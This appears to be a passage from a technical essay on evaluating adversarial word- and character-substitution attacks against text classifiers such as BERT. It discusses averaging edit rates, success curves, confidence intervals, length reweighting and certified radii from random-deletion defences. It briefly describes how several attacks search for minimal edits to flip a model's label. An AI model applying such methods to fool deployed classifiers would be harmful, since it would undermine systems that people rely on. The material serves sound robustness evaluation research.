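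Averaging the percentage of words changed is reasonable when the aim is to find out how heavily an attack alters a typical text, because it gives each text equal weight. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes averaging percentages as "always wrong", and points out that no shopkeeper would price two items by averaging their discounts. That objection is right for totals, such as a bill, but too strong as a general rule. It is a mistake, however, to multiply the average percentage by an average text length and report the result as a number of words.

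### Deriving the gap

The size of the error depends on how the edited fraction varies with length. Write a bar over a symbol for its mean over the test set. The covariance of fraction and length is

cov(ρ, L) = mean of (ρ − ρ̄)(L − L̄)

It is negative if longer texts tend to have smaller edited fractions. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term leaves

cov(ρ, L) = mean of ρL − ρ̄ × L̄

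For every text, ρL is the edit count k, so

k̄ = ρ̄ × L̄ + cov(ρ, L)

In the example, the short text is 13.5 percentage points above the mean fraction and 95 words below the mean length, and the long text is the reverse. Both products are −12.8, so the covariance is −12.8 words, and 17.3 − 12.8 = 4.5. Dividing the formula by L̄ gives the pooled fraction:

k̄ / L̄ = ρ̄ + cov(ρ, L) / L̄

The gap disappears if all the texts have the same length, if they all have the same edited fraction, or if length and edited fraction are uncorrelated. Otherwise, its direction depends on how the number of required edits grows with length. If edits grow more slowly than length (α below 1 in the earlier scaling rule), longer texts have smaller edited fractions, so multiplying the mean length by the mean fraction overestimates the mean number of edited words.

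Attacking 10,000 texts instead of 100 makes both averages more precise, but they still converge to different values. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011), which deals with the same choice in mass spectrometry, shows that the expected value of a mean of ratios doesn't depend on how many ratios are averaged.

The two averages can even rank attacks in opposite orders on the same texts. Here attack A is the one from the example above.

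| Attack | Edits in 10-word text | Edits in 200-word text | Mean count | Mean fraction | Pooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| B | 1 | 20 | 10.5 | 10% | 10% |

Attack B seems to change less text by mean fraction but more by mean count. When attacks are tested on the same texts, the pooled fraction always ranks them in the same order as the mean count, because it is the mean count divided by a constant.

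### Checking a published result

The gap may explain a mismatch in Yang and colleagues' IMDB results. For PDP's attacks on BERT, multiplying the average percentage changed by the average length (2.87% of 215 words) gives 6.2 words, 1.7 more than the reported average of 4.52. If the formula explains the whole difference, the covariance is −1.7 words and the pooled fraction is 2.1%.

However, the 2.87% and the 4.52 words cover only successful attacks, while the 215-word average covers the whole dataset. If the reviews that PDP broke had averaged 157 words, the figures would match with no covariance at all. That seems unlikely, because PDP broke 899 of the 1,000 reviews it attacked, and the other 101 would have to average about 727 words for all 1,000 to average 215. So at least part of the gap probably comes from longer reviews having smaller edited fractions.

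Averages taken over different sets of texts are easy to combine by mistake. The TextAttack documentation page on adversarial attacks reports that its example attack changed 15.5% of the words on average and that the inputs averaged 18.97 words. Multiplying these gives 2.9 changed words per text, but the percentage covers only the successful attacks, while the length covers all 200 inputs, including the 43 that the software never attacked. The page also describes all 157 attempts as successes, although only 128 succeeded.

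### Averages over successes only

Most papers on word replacement average the edit size over successful attacks, since a failed attack has no adversarial text to measure. This average can make a stronger attack look worse.

Suppose one attack breaks 50 of 100 texts with two edits each. A second attack breaks the same 50 texts, also with two edits each, and breaks 30 more with eight edits each. The first attack averages 2 edits. The second averages

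(50 × 2 + 30 × 8) / 80 = 4.25

The second attack matches the first on every text the first one breaks, and it breaks 30 more. Its average edit size is more than twice as high because those 30 texts were hard to break and the first attack's average leaves them out.

Choosing an attack by its success-only mean alone can favour one that almost always fails. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), a paper on image attacks, gives an extreme case. It calls this mean a "conditional average distortion", where the condition is success. In one test, the researchers made adversarial images using one classifier and tried them on a more robust version of it. The attack with the lowest average distortion, 4.63, succeeded on only 1% of the images, or about ten pictures. The attack with the highest success rate, 12%, averaged 10.26.

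The problem is harder to spot when it is smaller. Liang and colleagues compare their PivotAttack with an earlier attack, LimeAttack, and treat a lower perturbation rate as better. Against one model, PivotAttack succeeded more often than LimeAttack on two sets of film-review sentences but changed a larger share of the words.

| Dataset | PivotAttack: success rate | PivotAttack: words changed | LimeAttack: success rate | LimeAttack: words changed |
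|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 46.4% | 6.1% | 43.6% | 5.8% |
| MR | 51.5% | 6.0% | 48.8% | 5.1% |

A short calculation shows whether extra successes could account for the higher average. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two success rates and a₁ and a₂ the average edit sizes. If the second attack breaks every text the first one does at the same cost, its extra texts must have an average size of

(s₂a₂ − s₁a₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

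For the invented attacks above, this gives (80 × 4.25 − 50 × 2) / 30 = 8, as it should. For SST-2, assuming the averages cover successes only, it gives about 11%, or two words in an 18-word sentence, which is quite plausible for texts that LimeAttack couldn't break. For MR it gives about 22%, or four words in an 18-word sentence. This is possible too, but only if the extra texts were unusually hard, so PivotAttack may also have made more edits than LimeAttack on the MR sentences that both attacks broke.

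### Comparing the same texts

The most direct fix is to average only over texts on which both attacks succeeded. In the invented example, both attacks then average two edits, and the second is stronger because its success rate is 80%, compared with 50% for the first.

Yang and colleagues do something similar when they count, text by text, which attack needed the fewest replacements. Neither of the two attacks they compare with PDP had the lowest count outright on any text in any dataset. They also plot PDP's edit count for each IMDB review against another attack's, which shows whether a difference in the averages comes from most of the texts or from a few extreme ones.

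A drawback of averaging only over the texts that both attacks break is that these tend to be the easy ones. If one attack breaks very few texts, the comparison covers only those that almost any attack could break. The shared set also changes with each pair of attacks, so an attack's average can differ from one comparison to the next. With several attacks, it is simpler to keep every text and assign an edit size to each failure.

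### Medians that include failures

If an attack with a limit of ten edits fails on a text, the researcher can record the result as "more than ten", but computing a mean requires a specific number. Scoring each failure as F edits gives the two invented attacks means of 1 + 0.5F and 3.4 + 0.2F. The second attack correctly gets the lower mean whenever F is above 8, but the size of its lead depends on the choice of F.

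A median depends only on the order of the values, so it can include failed attacks recorded only as "more than ten" edits. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) use this approach for images. They record infinity for a failed attack and zero for an input the model already misclassified, so the median is the size of change at which half of the inputs fool the model. The next table applies this method to the invented attacks, with a limit of ten edits.

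| Measure | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Mean over successes | 2 | 4.25 |
| Mean over texts that both broke | 2 | 2 |
| Median with failures included | 2 | 2 |
| 75th percentile with failures included | more than 10 | 8 |

The median here is the smallest number of edits that breaks at least half of the texts. Many programs instead take the midpoint of the 50th and 51st values in a set of 100. By that method, the first attack would have no usable median, because those values are 2 and "more than 10", and the second would have a median of 5. A paper should state which convention it uses when a success rate is this close to 50%. The 75th percentile avoids the problem and separates the two attacks clearly.

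An attack that succeeds on less than 50% of the test set has no median size to report. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), whose convention Pintor and colleagues follow, leaves such attacks off its plots of median size. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), one attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one model, and the results table has a dash in place of its median. For a strong defence or a weak attack on text, only a lower percentile, such as the 10th, may be available.

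Counting early mistakes as zero also changes the median. In the TextAttack example, the median falls between the 57th and 58th smallest of the 128 successful edits if the 43 early mistakes are counted as zeros, and is the 79th smallest if they are left out. The first median reflects the model's ordinary mistakes as well as its resistance to attack, as accuracy under attack does. The second excludes those mistakes, as attack success rate does.

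A median still needs a success rate beside it, because it can't show what happened to the hardest inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack by Pintor and colleagues had a median size of 7.58 and succeeded on 93.9% of images in the tests in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. That paper's own attack had a median of 12.10 but never failed. The first was better at making small changes to typical images, and the second was better at breaking all of them. (The sizes are sums of pixel changes, averaged over three models.)

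Multiplying the median edited fraction by the median text length won't reliably give the median edit count either, because the text with the median edit count may not be the text with the median edited fraction.

### A better defence or a worse attack

Papers disagree about whether a high average is good. Meng and colleagues, who test defences, take a higher replacement rate to mean a more robust model. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) says much the same is usually true of image classifiers. Papers that introduce attacks prefer a lower average. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) counts a lower perturbation rate as a better result, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) treats a lower average as a sign of a stronger attack on images.

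The two readings are compatible because the edit size depends on both the model and the attack. A higher average suggests that a model is harder to fool when the attack is held fixed, and that an attack makes more edits than necessary when the model is held fixed. A single average without a comparison supports neither conclusion. On IMDB, for example, the same BERT model looks about three times as robust under TextFooler, which changes 8.5% of words, as under PDP, which changes 2.9%.

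Both readings also assume that the averages cover comparable texts, and a defence can easily break that assumption. The second invented attack averages 4.25 edits over 80 successful attacks. If a defence protects the 30 texts that needed eight edits but does nothing for the other 50, the average among the attacks that still succeed falls to 2. The model then looks less robust by the replacement rate, although the defence stopped 30 of the 80 attacks.

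Something like this may have happened in the tests by Meng and colleagues. On IMDB, their pretraining method lowered BAE-R's success rate from 54.0% to 48.0%, but the share of words replaced also fell, from 3.0% to 2.3%. If the defence saved some texts and did not affect the attacks on the rest, the earlier formula gives an average of about 9% of words replaced in the saved texts before the defence. Those texts would have needed larger edits than the rest, so excluding them would lower the average.

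An edit limit strengthens this effect. If a defence raises the number of words that must be changed to break a text from 15 to 25, an attack with a 20-word limit fails, and the text drops out of the average instead of raising it. Meng and colleagues rely on success rates for a fair comparison, which is safer.

The case for a defence is much stronger when the attack's success rate falls and the average share of words replaced rises. Adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data, cut the success rate of Meng and colleagues' own attack on IMDB from 98.7% to 51.4%, while the share of words replaced rose from 3.5% to 7.4%. Either the remaining texts became harder to break, or the defence mainly protected the easy ones. If it had only protected the texts that were hardest to break, the average would have fallen.

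Researchers who compare defences using several attacks can also reduce the influence of any one attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends taking the best result from any attack on each example, instead of a separate average for each attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, do this for images by keeping the smallest successful change found by any attack in a large pool, and they build curves from those values. For text, if TextFooler breaks a review with five edits and PDP breaks it with three, the review's value is three edits. Adding another attack can only lower a text's value or leave it unchanged, so a median that includes failures can't rise. A mean over successes can still rise, because the new attack may break difficult texts that none of the others could.

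## Drawing success curves that can be compared

A success curve gives the attack success rate at every edit limit, so it shows differences that an average hides. An average of three edits, for example, could mean that the attack succeeded on every text after three edits, or on half of them after one and the rest after five. The same attack results produce two curves, one for limits on the number of edits and one for limits on the share of the text changed. Which of two models looks stronger can depend on the curve.

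### Building both curves from one set of results

Start with the n texts that the model classifies correctly before any attack. For each text i, record its length L_i and the fewest edits, k_i, with which the attack changed the label. Then

count curve at limit b = (number of texts with k_i ≤ b) / n

fraction curve at limit r = (number of texts with k_i / L_i ≤ r) / n

The table gives invented results for five texts.

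| Text | Length (words) | Fewest edits found | Edited fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| 5 | 100 | attack failed | none |

The count curve reaches 20% at one edit, 60% at two and 80% at six. The fraction curve reaches 20% at a limit of 3%, 40% at 5%, 60% at 10% and 80% at 12.5%. Text 4 is the last text to be attacked successfully on the count curve and the first on the fraction curve.

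No attack on text 5 succeeds, but the text still counts towards n, so both curves level off at 80%. Leaving it out would raise both curves to 100% and hide the failure.

If the attack had its own limit, each curve is reliable only up to a certain point. Suppose the attack gave up after 20 edits. A failure then means the text would have needed more than 20 edits, so the count curve is reliable up to 20. But 20 edits is 20% of a 100-word text and only 5% of a 400-word text. If the attack failed on the 400-word text, the fraction curve is reliable only up to 5%, because a few more edits might have succeeded. A percentage cap limits the count curve instead. With a cap of 25%, the search stops after two edits in an 8-word text, so a failure there leaves the count curve reliable only up to two edits.

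Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing results at a single limit with curves of this kind. Conventions vary. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, include inputs that the model already gets wrong, so their curves start at the ordinary error rate instead of zero. Scionis and colleagues plot the share of inputs still classified correctly, which falls as the limit rises. Li and colleagues used curves of that type to choose their limits for AG News and IMDB. Two models rarely get exactly the same texts right, so a comparison of success curves should use only the texts that both classify correctly. Otherwise, part of the difference between the curves may come from the choice of texts.

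### Why k_i is only an upper bound

If an attack finds an adversarial text with five edits, then five are enough, but four might have been enough too. According to Yoo and colleagues, a complete search would have to consider (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts for a text of W words with T possible replacements each. For a 20-word sentence with five replacements per word, that is about 3.7 quadrillion. Practical attacks try only a tiny share of these, so they can't guarantee that they use the fewest edits possible.

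The recorded k_i is therefore at least as large as the true minimum, and the true success curve lies on or above the measured one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a character-editing attack called Charmer against BERT on AG News. Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of texts with an average of 3.7 character edits, while a faster version succeeded on 95.9% with an average of 4.9. The same model would have looked more robust if tested with the faster version.

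Some attacks try to reduce the number of edits after their first success. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) describes one that replaces words in order of importance until the label flips. The attack then removes positions from its list one by one and searches for another adversarial text that changes only the remaining positions.

When an attack may make only a few edits, an exhaustive search like the one Yang and colleagues ran can find the exact success curve. The curve is exact only for the replacements they allowed, and allowing more could raise it but not lower it.

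### Two models that swap places

Suppose the test set has one 10-word text and one 100-word text, and the attack always finds the true minimum.

| Model | 10-word text falls after | 100-word text falls after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 edit (10%) | 10 edits (10%) |
| B | 3 edits (30%) | 2 edits (2%) |

These four results give the following points on the success curves.

| Limit | Model A: texts lost | Model B: texts lost |
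|---|---|---|
| 1 edit | 50% | 0% |
| 2 edits | 50% | 50% |
| 3 edits | 50% | 100% |
| 10 edits | 100% | 100% |
| 3% of words | 0% | 50% |
| 10% of words | 100% | 50% |
| 30% of words | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of one edit, the attack succeeds on half the texts against A and on none against B. With a limit of 3%, it succeeds on half against B and on none against A, because the limit allows three edits in the long text and none in the short one. A paper that reported only one of these results would recommend B if it used the one-edit limit and A if it used the 3% limit.

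The size of the limit matters as well as the unit. Model B is weaker at three edits, and model A is weaker at 10%, so it would be wrong to conclude that A is weaker "by count" or that B is weaker "by percentage".

The two units can rank two models differently only if each model is easier to break on some of the texts. If model A took no more edits to break than model B on every text, dividing both counts by the text's length would keep that order, and A's success curve would be on or above B's in both units.

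The reversal can be complete when some attacks fail. Suppose A falls after two edits in the short text and never in the long one, while B falls after three edits in the long text and never in the short one. A then does no better than B at any limit on the number of edits, and B does no better than A at any percentage limit.

### One long run or a new run at each limit

The way to draw a curve with the least computation is to run the attack once with no edit limit, record each k_i, and then count how many fall within each limit. The alternative is to run the whole attack separately with a limit of one edit, then two, then three, and so on.

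For a greedy attack that stops at its first success, such as TextFooler, both methods give the same curve, because the limit doesn't affect which edits the attack makes. A run with a limit of three edits is the start of the unlimited run. Charmer works this way too. At each step, it ranks the positions in the text, tries every character at the top few, keeps the change that harms the model most and stops once the model gets the answer wrong. *HotFlip* (2017), an early attack that swaps characters, likewise produces a text within r edits after r steps of its search. The query limit must also be the same for both methods, since a rerun with fewer queries might stop earlier.

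Cutting off one long run can be misleading if the attack's choice of edits depends on its limit. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that gives every position in the text a probability of being changed, with the probabilities adding up to no more than the limit. The attack repeatedly adjusts these probabilities using the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input would affect the output), then samples texts from them. With a limit of six edits, it may choose six words that each weaken the prediction a little, whereas with a limit of two it may choose the two words that matter most and still succeed. Cutting off the six-edit run at two edits would record a failure at that limit.

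Attacks that can undo their edits raise the same difficulty. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) describes a search that can replace another word, restore an original word, or do both in one step. With only the first move, it would be an ordinary greedy search. An edit limit affects which moves are available, so it can change the path the search takes.

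The researcher needn't rerun the attack at every limit. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on images, doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success. For a text, the researcher might try four edits, then eight if the attack fails at four, then six if it succeeds at eight. An attack with random steps may succeed at a limit of four and fail at five, which would make the curve dip. Defining k_i as the smallest number of edits in any successful run avoids this. If that run had a limit of eight but used only five edits, k_i is five.

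Rounding can also make the two methods disagree. A 10% limit on an 8-word text allows 0.8 edits. If reruns round this up to one edit, the attack can succeed at the 10% limit, but the formula for the fraction curve counts that success only from 12.5%, since one word is an eighth of the text. The researcher should apply the same rounding rule to both methods.

### Steps, crossings and single points

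An 8-word text can have 12.5%, 25% or 37.5% of its words edited, but nothing in between. If every text in a test set had eight words, the fraction curve would stay at zero up to 12.5%, jump, and stay flat until 25%. It would match the count curve except for the axis labels. Yang and colleagues' SNLI sentences range from 2 to 30 words, so the first possible edit falls anywhere from 3.3% to 50%. The curve therefore has many small steps and a few large ones.

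The large steps tend to fall on round percentages. One edit in 10 words, two in 20 and three in 30 are all exactly 10%, so "under 10%" and "at most 10%" can give noticeably different success rates. Drawing the curve as steps shows these jumps, while a smooth line would suggest results at limits that no short text can meet exactly.

Curves can also cross, and then the better attack or model depends on the limit. Hou and colleagues tested seven attacks on BERT under six percentage limits, using film-review sentences from SST-2. Three of the attacks had these success rates.

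| Attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 19.4% | 44.0% | 72.4% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| BAE-R | 20.1% | 53.6% | 70.5% | 81.3% | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| TextGrad | 31.6% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 95.8% |

At 25%, the limit used for the main results, BERT-Attack and BAE-R look equally strong, only 0.2 points apart. But BAE-R is almost 10 points ahead at 10%, and BERT-Attack leads by 3.5 at 20%. TextGrad leads at every limit, so comparing it with the others at a single limit leaves out much less information.

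The curves for BERT-Attack and BAE-R cross three times in the table, but two of those crossings depend on BERT-Attack's result at 25%. BERT-Attack gains 1.6 points between 20% and 25%, then 5.6 between 25% and 30%. The other six attacks all gain more in the first interval than in the second. Perhaps the 25% figure came from a separate run. If BERT-Attack's success rate there were about 89%, the curves would cross only once, between 10% and 15%.

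Rankings of image classifiers are just as sensitive to the limit. When Risse and colleagues compared four training methods meant to make models robust, adversarial training had the lowest error rate (38%) at the smallest of three limits and the highest (92%) at the largest. They also proved that for any two sets of limits with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier does better than the other at every limit in the first set and worse at every limit in the second. Of 22 robustness papers they checked from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at only one limit. In the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, changing the limit on one common measure of pixel change moved 17 of 20 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

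A histogram of edit counts can suggest that two success curves cross when they don't. Fazla and colleagues found that successful attacks with one to three edits were most common against a BiLSTM, then BERT, then RoBERTa, and that the order reversed at four or more. They conclude that more robust models require more extensive changes. But each text can be broken only once, so a model with more failures at low edit counts has fewer texts left to fail at higher ones. Suppose an attack breaks 60 of 100 texts on one model with up to three edits and 10 more with four or more, while on another model it breaks 40 and then 20 more. The attack has more successes in the higher range against the second model, but that model's success curve is still lower, at 40% against 60% after three edits and 60% against 70% overall.

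Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a limit by measuring the area under the curve of inputs still classified correctly. They divide it by the area for an imaginary model that resists attacks on each input as well as the best real model for that input. If every text is eventually misclassified, the area is the mean of the k_i, or of the edited fractions, so for text the score still depends on the unit. In the example with models A and B, the imaginary model misclassifies the two texts after 3 and 10 edits, a mean of 6.5. A scores 5.5 / 6.5, or 85%, and B scores 2.5 / 6.5, or 38%. With edited fractions, A scores 50% and B scores 80%.

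### How precise a curve is

Each point on a success curve is a proportion, so an approximate 95% confidence interval for a success rate p measured on n texts is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Yang and colleagues' exhaustive search broke 56.5% of 200 MR sentences with three edits, with an interval of ±6.9 percentage points. The formula for this interval is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack breaks none of 200 texts, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 1.9%.

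These intervals apply to one limit at a time, so a reader who scans the whole curve for its most striking point needs a wider band. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that covers the entire curve with 95% confidence, extending √(ln 40 / 2n) above and below the measured curve. That is 9.6 percentage points for 200 texts and 4.3 for 1,000.

Comparing two models on the same texts is more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because only the texts on which the models differ affect the comparison. Suppose that at three edits, the attack succeeds against both models on 70 of 200 texts, against only the first on 30 and against only the second on 14. The success rates are 50% and 42%. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 8 points ± 9.7, which could easily be chance. Pairing the results by text gives 8 ± 6.4, which excludes zero. For a whole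 curve, the researcher can resample the texts many times, keeping each text's results for both models together, and recalculate the difference curve each time.

None of these intervals account for error from a weak attack. Testing a million texts would make the curve very precise, but a weak attack could still put it far below the true one.

### Splitting the texts by length

When all the texts in a group have the same length, a percentage limit corresponds to a fixed number of edits, so the two units always rank models in the same order. In the two-text example, splitting by length shows that A is weaker on the short text and B on the long one in either unit. Real groups cover a range of lengths, but keeping that range narrow removes most of the disagreement between the units.

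*Hearing the Unspoken*, the 2026 study of attacks on speech recognition, includes a split of this kind. The attack uses a language model to predict what a speaker will say next from the start of an utterance, then adds quiet noise to a three-second stretch of the speech that follows. The measure of damage is the word error rate, the word-level Levenshtein distance between the recogniser's transcript and the correct transcript, divided by the length of the correct transcript. An attack succeeds if it raises this rate by at least 10 percentage points. The results below are for an attack trained on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, and given two seconds of speech to predict from.

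| Test set | 1–5 words | 6–15 words | 16 or more words | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | no utterances | 91.2% of 194 | 74.9% of 1,337 | 77.0% |
| Common Voice | 95.3% of 383 | 97.9% of 10,189 | 95.7% of 254 | 97.8% |

On LibriSpeech, success fell by 16 points from medium to long utterances. It fell more, from 89.7% to 63.1%, for an attack trained on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

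The study attributes the drop to extra context, but the measure itself may account for some of it. The study notes that the word error rate is inflated on short utterances. Three invented words add 100 points to a three-word utterance but only 15 to a 20-word one. It argues that the success rate avoids this because it records only whether the increase reached 10 points. This stops a few extreme values from dominating an average, but the threshold is still a fraction of the utterance's length. One extra error is enough in an utterance of up to ten words, while a 16-word utterance needs two and a 30-word one needs three. The noise also covers three seconds however long the person speaks, so it can reach a smaller share of a long utterance. Reporting the number of extra errors as well would help separate these effects from the benefit of context.

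The study also warns about comparing its settings with each other. An attack that listens for longer needs longer recordings, so the LibriSpeech test set shrinks from 1,850 utterances with one second of listening to 1,051 with four. The remaining utterances are also longer. The same happens on a fraction curve if the researcher drops texts that are too short to edit. With strict limits, the point at 5% would leave out every text of fewer than 20 words, and the point at 10% only those of fewer than 10. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the same n at every limit and counting a text as unbroken until the limit allows an edit.

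### Reweighting two test sets

The overall success rates for the two sets of recordings, 77.0% and 97.8%, are 20.8 points apart, but the sets contain very different mixes of lengths. Long utterances make up 87% of LibriSpeech and 2% of Common Voice. Reweighting gives both sets the same mix:

adjusted success rate = sum over length groups of (w_g × success rate in group g)

where w_g is the share of group g in the chosen mix, and the shares add up to 1. For a success curve, the researcher repeats the calculation at every limit.

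LibriSpeech has no short utterances, so the comparison has to leave out that group. The remaining Common Voice utterances are 97.6% medium and 2.4% long. With those weights, LibriSpeech's success rate becomes

0.976 × 91.2% + 0.024 × 74.9% = 90.8%

Common Voice stays at 97.8%, and the gap shrinks to 7 points. With LibriSpeech's mix instead (12.7% medium and 87.3% long), Common Voice falls to 96.0%, LibriSpeech stays at 77.0%, and the gap is 19 points.

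The two answers differ because length matters much more on LibriSpeech than on Common Voice. Length therefore explains most of the original gap under one mix and very little under the other, and neither mix is the correct one. A paper that reports an adjusted figure should state the mix it used and give the results for each length group, which here are 6.7 points apart for medium utterances and 20.8 points apart for long ones.

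Reweighting also reduces precision when it relies on a small group. LibriSpeech's original 77.0% has a margin of about ±2.1 points. The adjusted 90.8% depends almost entirely on 194 medium utterances, so its margin is ±3.9 points.

Adjusting for length doesn't remove the other differences between datasets. Before any attack, the recogniser gets about 26% of words wrong on Common Voice and 2% on LibriSpeech. According to the study, this is the main reason attacks on Common Voice nearly always succeed. The recordings also differ in accent and sound quality. Text datasets can differ in task, in how the classifier was trained for it and in how many usable synonyms the attack finds.

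Reweighting also cannot fill an empty group. Yang and colleagues' SNLI sentences average 8 words and never exceed 30, while their IMDB reviews average 215 and start at 6. Few lengths have enough texts from both datasets for a comparison. Very wide groups would only hide the problem, because a group for "16 or more words" could contain mostly 20-word texts in one dataset and mostly 200-word texts in the other.

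## Reading guarantees that are stated in edits

A certified radius is a number of edits within which no attack of the stated kind can change the model's answer. A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe. Exhaustive search can establish a small radius on short texts, but larger radii come from a mathematical bound on how much a given number of edits can change the model's output.

### How random deletion produces a radius

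CERT-ED, the defence by Huang and colleagues, makes thousands of copies of the input, deletes each word in each copy with probability p, and runs an ordinary classifier on the remaining words. With p = 0.5, one copy of "The plot is thin but the acting shines" might read "plot thin acting" and another "The is but shines". CERT-ED then returns the most common label across the copies.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. Random deletion removes all r of them with probability p^r, and what remains is then the same as if the attack had never happened. In the other cases, at least one replaced word survives, and the bound assumes the worst about how the classifier responds. The attack can therefore lower the leading label's share of the vote by at most 1 − p^r and raise the runner-up's share by at most the same amount. The leading label stays ahead if

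μ₁ − μ₂ > 2(1 − p^r)

where μ₁ is a lower bound on the leading label's share and μ₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2)⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down". Replacements are the worst case in this bound, so the radius also covers insertions, deletions and mixtures of the three. The radius is a Levenshtein distance counted in words. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses this certificate and states it for r edits, not for a share of the text.

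The table shows the lead that each radius requires when p = 0.9.

| Radius | Lead needed (percentage points) | Two-label vote with that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 60% to 40% |
| 2 | 38.0 | 69% to 31% |
| 3 | 54.2 | 77% to 23% |
| 4 | 68.8 | 84% to 16% |
| 5 | 81.9 | 91% to 9% |
| 6 | 93.7 | 97% to 3% |
| 7 | 104.3 | impossible |

For a unanimous vote, μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0, so the formula gives log₀.₉(0.5) = 6.58, which rounds down to 6. No text, however long, can have a larger radius at this deletion rate. Six edits are 60% of a 10-word text and 1.5% of a 400-word article.

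Computing the true vote shares would require checking every possible pattern of deletions, so Huang and colleagues estimate them from 4,000 random copies. They set the bounds so that each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Each guarantee therefore carries a small chance that an unlucky sample produced too large a radius.

A radius also depends on which edits the attacker can make, so two papers may report different radii for the same vote. For a vote of 95% to 5% at p = 0.9, the radius is 5 for any kind of edit, 6 for deletions only and 21 for insertions only. The radius of 21 applies to the text that the model receives. If an attacker made that text by adding up to 21 words to an original, the model would have given the original the same answer.

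### Checking the ceiling against published radii

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on AG News, IMDB, SpamAssassin (spam and ordinary email), LUN (reliable and unreliable news) and SatNews (real and satirical news). The table compares their median radii with the largest radius the formula allows for a unanimous sample of 4,000 copies.

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | AG News | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN | SatNews |
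|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 99% | 68 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 19 | 16 |

At 90%, the medians for SpamAssassin (average length 228 words) and LUN (270 words) are both 6, the highest value possible. At least half of the texts in each dataset reached that maximum, so these medians reflect the choice of deletion rate as much as the classifier's robustness. The deletion rate also contributes to the zeros at 50%, where a perfect vote would give a radius of exactly 1. A finite sample isn't enough to prove that the vote is perfect, so the result is just under 1 and rounds down to 0.

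Raising the deletion rate raises the ceiling on the radius but leaves the classifier with fewer words. With 99% deletion, a 38-word AG News item loses all its words about 68% of the time. Accuracy on AG News fell to 25%, no better than guessing among four topics. On SatNews, where texts average 385 words, accuracy was still 86%. Longer texts can tolerate more deletion, so text length indirectly affects the radius.

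Huang and colleagues chose the best of three deletion rates for each dataset in their main comparison. The last column below is the median radius divided by the average length, so it only roughly estimates the share of a typical text that the guarantee covers.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Deletion rate | Median radius | Radius ÷ average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 2 | 5.3% |
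| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 2 | 0.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 6 | 2.6% |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 6 | 2.2% |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 8 | 2.1% |

SatNews has the largest guarantee by count and AG News has the largest by fraction. But SatNews leads only because its deletion rate is higher. At a 90% deletion rate, its median is 5, behind SpamAssassin and LUN. IMDB and SpamAssassin make a fairer comparison because their lengths and deletion rates are almost the same. IMDB's radius is a third of SpamAssassin's, probably because a review's sentiment can depend on fewer words than an email's classification as spam.

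Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, removed the fixed ceiling by deleting more from longer texts. In a text of L words, the deletion rate is

max(minimum rate, 1 − m/L)

where m is the average number of words left in a long text. With a 90% minimum and m = 23, a 230-word text has a 90% deletion rate and a 460-word text has 95%. The ceiling rises from 6 edits to about 13, which is close to 3% of the text in both cases. Below 230 words, the rate stays at 90% and the ceiling stays at 6. The limit on the guarantee therefore behaves like a count for short texts and like a fraction for long ones.

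On SpamAssassin, the mean radius rose from 5.0 with CERT-ED to 6.3 with AdaptDel, and to 12.4 with AdaptDel+, a version that tunes the deletion rate for each range of text lengths. The results table labels these rows "Yelp", but their accuracy figures match SpamAssassin. Much of the gain from AdaptDel+ may come from deleting more words, since CERT-ED reached a median radius of 10 at a 95% deletion rate.

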